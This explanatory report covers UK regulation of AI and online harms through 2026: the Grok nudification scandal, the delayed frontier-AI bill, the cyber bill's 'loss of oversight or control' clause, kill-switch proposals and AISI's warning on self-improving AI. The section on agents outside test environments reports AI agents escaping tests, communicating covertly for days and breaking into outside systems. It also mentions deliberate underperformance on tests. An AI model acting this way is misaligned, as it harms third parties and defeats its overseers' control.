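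The main difficulty will be defining a romantic companion, because people use general chatbots for companionship as well as apps designed for it. If the ban covers only apps sold as companions, teenagers can still ask a general chatbot to play a boyfriend. Extending it to every chatbot capable of that role may mean that adults have to prove their age even for unrelated tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet. A workable rule would probably require general chatbots to refuse romantic role play unless the user has proved they are an adult.

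### Objections

Musk's complaint about censorship is weak in the Grok case, because Ofcom is asking whether X dealt properly with images that were already illegal to share, and Ofcom does not order platforms to remove particular posts. The complaint is stronger against the measures that followed, because automated tools that search for unknown images will sometimes flag innocent ones, and age checks affect adults who want to see lawful material. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) argues that free speech and privacy have become less prominent in the debate as ministers have focused on children, and that the rules keep changing in a rush.

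A second objection concerns ministers' power to rewrite an Act by regulation. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises a network of online safety campaigners, told Tech Policy Press that the change amounted to introducing "a third of the Online Safety Act" (*UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*). However, ministers cannot use the power to change the Act's definition of harm, and both Houses must approve the regulations, although they almost never refuse and can seldom make amendments. Ministers could meet much of the objection by publishing a full draft early and giving a committee time to suggest changes.

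Enforcement abroad is the most practical difficulty. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Ministers can extend the new duties to foreign AI services with links to Britain, such as a significant number of users, and a court can order British internet providers to block a service wherever its owner is. The threat of blocking should matter to a company like X, which earns money in Britain, but much less to the maker of a free nudification program that people run on their own computers, because there is no service to block. The police can pursue a user who creates or shares an image, but under section 99 they cannot prosecute him just for having the program.

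### Why Parliament moved quickly

The nudification offence took effect about six months after the Grok scandal began. That timing makes the government look somewhat faster than it was, because the offence on abuse-image generators had been in the bill since early 2025 and the government had promised to ban nudification tools before the scandal. Readers of Ofcom's November 2024 letter could also work out which chatbots the Act missed, but ministers did not propose a power to cover them until 16 months later.

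Still, Parliament acted far faster than it did on the original Act. It had a suitable bill that was nearly finished and a regulator with staff and powers. The victims were identifiable, the pictures were public, and almost nobody was prepared to defend the images. Sharing them was already a crime, so legislators knew what they were banning and only had to extend the law to the tools. Supporters of a law on the most capable models have had few of these advantages.

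## The promised law on the most powerful AI models

Parliament banned nudification tools within months of the Grok scandal, but by early December 2026 no government had introduced a bill on the companies that build the most capable models. Labour had promised one in its 2024 manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the manifesto's pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The closest that Keir Starmer's or Andy Burnham's government came was a clause on AI agents, which Burnham's ministers added to a cyber security bill after agents being tested had broken into other organisations' systems.

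### A short bill that never appeared

The pledge covered only a few developers and left everyone else who makes or uses AI to the existing regulators. It was also close to the Conservatives' position, since Rishi Sunak's ministers had conceded in February 2024 that such rules would probably be necessary one day.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Starmer's government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful AI models, but its list of bills included none on AI. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate on AI in 2025. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give AISI independence from ministers.

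The *Guardian* later reported that the planned bill was short and would have required companies to give AISI their large models for testing. The biggest developers already did this by agreement, so the law would have mattered mainly when one of them found testing inconvenient or, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, left AISI's tests until after release. A duty to submit a model for testing is much weaker than a requirement to get a licence. If AISI had found that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer could still have released it, unless the law also let somebody stop it.

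### Growth first

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and agreed to act on all 50 of its recommendations. Most aimed to expand the industry. They included a twentyfold increase in the state's computing capacity for AI by 2030, "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily, and a national library of public data for training models. The plan supported AISI and its research. It also called for regulators to report each year on how they had helped innovation, and suggested that ministers consider a central body with a higher tolerance of risk if the regulators did too little. Starmer said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it.

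Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, wrote the plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state body that funds research, and had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. He became Starmer's adviser on AI when the plan came out, held the post until that summer, and later joined Anthropic. MPs asked how ministers were managing the overlap between his public roles and private interests. Their questions are not evidence that he acted improperly, and advisers who know the industry often have a stake in it. But the government had chosen an investor to write its main AI policy while it was deciding whether to put duties on AI companies, and it had no comparable adviser whose job was to argue for the promised law.

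The government then delayed the bill repeatedly. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas but had put it off to stay in line with Donald Trump's administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright. Kyle moved to the business department in September, and Liz Kendall replaced him.

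In February 2026 an MP on the committee examining the cyber bill asked whether the next King's Speech might revive the AI bill. The chair ruled the question irrelevant, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a transcript of the session. The speech, on 13 May, contained no AI bill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences* that the cyber bill would continue through Parliament in the new session.

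### The reasons for delay

Ministers were reportedly worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That concern is reasonable for heavy regulation but applies poorly to the planned bill. A duty to submit models for testing would apply to any company that sold its models in Britain, wherever its offices were, so a company could not avoid it by moving its researchers to Paris. The largest developers were also already bearing most of the cost.

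Relations with Washington better explain the delay. Almost all the companies the bill would have covered are American, and Trump's administration was openly hostile to foreign rules on American technology. Britain was also seeking American investment. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised alongside it to spend £31 billion in Britain. Yet the delay won less goodwill than ministers might have hoped. Washington suspended talks on the agreement that December because of other trade disputes, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to make AISI wait for new models.

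Copyright made any AI bill harder to manage. Musicians, authors and publishers wanted to stop developers from training models on their work without permission. Peers who supported them held up the Data (Use and Access) Bill for weeks in 2025 by repeatedly sending it back to the Commons, although the bill was mostly about other things. A short bill on frontier AI would have given them another opportunity, and they were looking for one. When MPs debated the cyber bill on 6 January 2026, Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party asked for a register of the software that collects news articles to train AI. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official report of the debate, records that the minister, Ian Murray, called this an "ingenious" intervention and replied that the subject was outside the bill. Kyle decided to deal with safety and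 copyright together, so a measure on testing that was already agreed had to wait until the copyright dispute was settled, and it had not been.

Ministers also feared that rules would soon be obsolete. This is a strong argument against writing a list of dangerous abilities or a fixed amount of computing power into an Act, but a weak one against a general duty to let AISI test a model, because AISI can change its tests in weeks. Parliament had already dealt with this problem for self-driving vehicles by putting the basic duty in an Act and leaving ministers to revise the standard.

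In a LabourList article in December 2025, a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence blamed "competing priorities". That is probably true, but a shortage of parliamentary time explains little, because the session that opened in July 2024 lasted almost 22 months, about twice the usual length.

### Agents outside their test environments

The argument changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, working together in a test of their hacking abilities, had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to reported figures in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them then took part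 in the attack.

Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that Anthropic and the company running the tests had misunderstood each other, so models that should have been offline had access to the internet and had not deliberately escaped. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Meta and Google each disclosed one escape, and OpenAI eventually warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

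These incidents mattered for British policy because they happened during testing, before release. A regulator that acts only when somebody uses a product would not have helped prevent them. The incidents also showed that a voluntary system depends on companies reporting their own mistakes. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. AISI reported that month that agents in its own tests had attacked outsiders, so a state body would not necessarily have been more careful.

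In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everybody within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the dangers of AI with Burnham in the Commons, and that Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger's figure is one expert's judgement and cannot be checked against past cases, but ministers could not dismiss it as easily as a campaigner's warning, because his job was to make Anthropic's models safe.

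### Four designs for a law

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 to create an AI Authority. The Authority would have checked that existing regulators were dealing with AI, looked for gaps between them and accredited independent auditors. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint an officer responsible for using it safely and fairly, and developers would have had to keep records of the material they used to train it. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Sunak called the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, without government support, and it made no further progress before the session ended.

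His authority would have helped a job applicant who didn't know which regulator to complain to, but it was less suited to frontier models. The duty to appoint an officer would have applied to a small recruitment agency as well as to OpenAI, and nothing in the design was meant to find out whether a new model could escape from a test.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has proposed something closer to Labour's pledge. A regulator would oversee the most advanced developers and enforce principles instead of detailed rules. A detailed rule might require a company to run a particular set of 280 biology questions on every new model, whereas a principle might require it to keep the risk of helping somebody make a biological weapon acceptably low. The company would choose its own tests and safeguards and explain them, and the regulator could challenge the explanation or demand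 more. This deals well with the fear that rules will become obsolete, because a principle still applies when a change in technology makes a test useless. Its weakness is that "acceptably low" means little until somebody with enough expertise and authority defines it. If the regulator's staff knew less than the company's, the company would in effect decide, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

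Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a much broader law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* set out a scheme that sorts AI by risk:

- Low-risk systems would have few duties.
- Organisations would have to disclose when and how they use systems that can significantly affect people.
- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance.
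- The law would ban some uses completely, possibly including subliminal manipulation and some kinds of profiling, after a public consultation.

Everyone in the supply chain, from a model's designer to the organisation using it, would have to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. A single statutory regulator would write codes, monitor the industry and punish offenders. The committee also wanted the law to make clear that having a person somewhere in the process does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement. This would have helped the pupils whose exam grades were lowered by a formula in 2020.

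The scheme resembles the EU's AI Act and has the same practical difficulty. Approving high-risk systems in advance could mean examining thousands of products, from recruitment software to police cameras, which might leave a new regulator little time for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. The government replied in November that it would keep its framework under review, but it did not address the scheme's design.

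The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill that month to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it. Mondaq quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. Nobody could develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, and would seek an international ban.

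Defining superintelligence by what it can do to a government avoids an argument about what intelligence is. But officials would have to know what a system could do to tell whether it was illegal, and a system able to subvert the authorities might also be able to do badly on their tests deliberately. The restrictions on precursors are more practical, because officials can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can measure a model's ability to deceive them. But these restrictions would need careful limits, since hospitals and universities use similar chips for harmless work.

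The larger problem is that companies train the leading models mostly in the United States and China. A British ban would stop Google DeepMind's staff in London from working on superintelligence but not their colleagues in California. Sobel's answer is the international agreement, and he has some potential allies. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a similar bill in the United States. Their bill would also pause AI development more generally until the country had safety rules.

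More than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would not get much further without government support, and it had not become law by early December.

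### The bill that was already there

Members who wanted rules sooner turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates 2018 regulations that require essential services (such as energy, water and hospitals) and some digital services (such as search engines) to protect their systems. The bill extends these regulations to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electricity use through smart appliances. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", whose failure might seriously affect the economy or society. Twelve regulators enforce the existing rules, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*.

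The bill was never intended as an AI law. Murray introduced it to MPs by describing how a criminal attack on a blood-testing company had delayed 11,000 hospital appointments in London. It does not cover Marks & Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover, the victims of the best-known British attacks of 2025, because ministers thought ordinary private companies should protect themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Stage of the bill | What happened on AI |
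|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Commons second reading | Murray cited criminals' use of AI as a reason for the bill |
| February | Commons committee | Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, declined to single out AI in incident reports |
| June | Later Commons stages | Sobel proposed a "kill switch" |
| September | Lords | Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power |
| 19 October | Lords | The government tabled its own clause on AI |
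| 24 November | Commons, on the Lords' amendments | MPs debated the AI clause |
| 7 December | Due back in the Lords | Peers were to consider the Commons' changes |

Narayan argued in February that it would be odd for the bill to specify AI as a risk factor for reporting when it specified no others. This was defensible, since a hospital with no working computers has the same problem whether a person or an agent caused it. But the cause matters for preventing the next incident. A hospital whose password was stolen needs better passwords, but if an agent did something nobody had asked it to do, every other organisation using that agent may need a warning.

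By October the government had changed its mind, at least in principle. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to "explore" changes to the bill to deal with loss of control, and to look at how organisations could report near misses. Officials noted that an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later the government tabled its clause.

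### "Loss of oversight or control"

Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. It works alongside the bill's ordinary duty to report, which falls on the organisations that run regulated services. An organisation must send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

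Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent starts changing pump settings without permission. The company would have a day to report which service was affected and three days to explain what it knew about the consequences. It might have to report the incident even if nobody's water stopped, because the bill covers significant incidents that compromise a system without interrupting the service. If the agent belonged to an IT contractor covered by the bill, the contractor would also have to identify the customers probably harmed and keep them informed. Ministers could then use the new clause to find out why the agent changed the settings.

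The water company may be unable to tell them, but the developer knows how it trained the model and whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The most important question about the clause is therefore whether it applies to developers, most of which are abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it does. She writes that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its models or make it test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

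Polo had feared the opposite, that only the victims might have to report. She spoke before the clause appeared, but her concern still applies to the reporting duty that Business Quarter describes. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because much of the scheme depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the clause. Smith describes the most that ministers might do with their powers. Until ministers make the regulations, a foreign developer has no new duty to hand over a model for testing.

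Regulating developers as critical suppliers also has limits. It suits a developer that sells a model directly to a water company, but it would be hard to apply to one that lets anybody download its model, because that developer may not know the water company exists. It covers only models that are important to an essential service, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving any British customer. Unless ministers use the clause more widely, a developer could have a similar accident in its own laboratory without having to report it to anyone in Britain. Fines would be hard to collect abroad, as Ofcom has found with 4chan.

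Smith also objected to the speed. Ministers tabled the clause after the bill had passed through the Commons, so MPs could consider it only as one of the Lords' amendments. They debated it on 24 November but settled little. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. Without an example, Parliament was being asked to trust whoever writes the regulations.

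Smith also warned that regulation could delay British access to new models, which companies need in order to find and repair flaws in their own software. She cited a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that AI companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures are weaker evidence than she suggests, because Britain had no law on frontier models and something else must have caused its 7 per cent. The EU's extra four percentage points are a better guide to the effect stricter rules might have, though other European laws may account for some of them.

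Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the clause is too narrow because a company cannot lose oversight of an agent it never watched. The words "or control" partly address this, since an agent that ignores its instructions may be out of control whether or not anyone was watching. His stronger objection is that reporting near misses would be voluntary under the bill. He gives the example of one of his own company's agents, which tried to fetch secrets from a live system but was stopped by the company's defences. Miller has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but aviation safety has long depended on reports of near misses, and a single blocked attempt may be the only warning before the same agent succeeds elsewhere.

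### The kill switch and a statutory institute

Sobel's earlier amendment would have given ministers a power of last resort. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, the technology secretary could have ordered a data centre to switch off the system or close down completely. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have had to give as much notice as possible so that the operator could challenge the order in the High Court. The data centre could have reopened only after taking steps to prevent a repetition.

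Eleven MPs supported the amendment, from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to the Conservative Desmond Swayne. The amendment also required reports on the causes of AI emergencies, including systems able to "escape human oversight" (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Lords AI committee when it called the real risks of AI "mundane" in 2018, proposed similar powers in September. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but the government rejected the idea.

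The argument for the power is that if somebody used a British data centre to attack the electricity grid, ministers would want to stop it within minutes, and preparing the equipment in advance would save time. But ministers would have to know about an attack before they could use the switch, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages for days before anybody noticed. A British switch would also have no effect on a model running in Texas. Closing a whole data centre could do serious harm, because the same building may hold patients' records and bank details. Isolating one system would be much safer than closing the building, so Sobel was right to include both powers. The rehearsals might have been the most valuable part, and ministers could require them without the switch.

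Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and independent peer, tabled three amendments to give AISI statutory powers, which might have made it less dependent on developers' permission. Lord Birt proposed replacing the separate regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could also recommend new sectors for regulation. The government resisted a single regulator, and AISI still had no statutory powers as the bill neared the end of its passage.

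On 4 December, Macfarlanes' *Portfolio Company Briefing* (2026) described the bill as in its final parliamentary stages. Each House had approved most of it, but the two still had to agree on a single text, so the AI clause and the new reporting deadlines were not yet law.

### The letter and the guardrails

AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 with its most serious warning so far. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the institute thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques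 would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of the evidence came from AISI's own tests. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months by February 2026, down from about eight months in the institute's 2025 estimate, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Doubling every five months means growth of about 5.3 times in a year, compared with about 2.8 times when doubling takes eight months. This is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but less direct evidence that they will soon improve themselves without people, which also depends on whether they can choose worthwhile research and on how much computing power they have.

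The next day Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees, about the letter. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that people must always keep control of AI. He also discussed an attack the previous week, in which hackers had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. He said there was evidence that AI had helped them, though investigations were continuing.

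The attack exposed a gap in the cyber bill, which left out government departments. In January Murray had told MPs that they were left out because ministers should not need to legislate for themselves. Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, had warned him that ministers talk about cyber security until something else takes priority, and that a legal duty would force them to pay attention. Burnham now promised an amendment, but it would only commit the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services, as Dowden had wanted.

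10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants governments to agree:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that dangerous systems stay out of the wrong hands.

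Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

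None of this puts a duty on developers. The first guardrail describes an ability that AISI says nobody can yet guarantee for much more capable systems. For the second and third, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, which they could decline. Stuart Harvey, who heads a data company, told ITPro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would be close to what Labour promised in 2024. The cabinet committee could propose a law of this kind, but Burnham did not announce one.

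The compact would not be binding either if it took the usual form of a G20 declaration, though it could give later laws a common standard. One advantage over a British Act is that the G20 includes the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models. The leaders' summit is due in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would be about five times as great by the summit as when he spoke.
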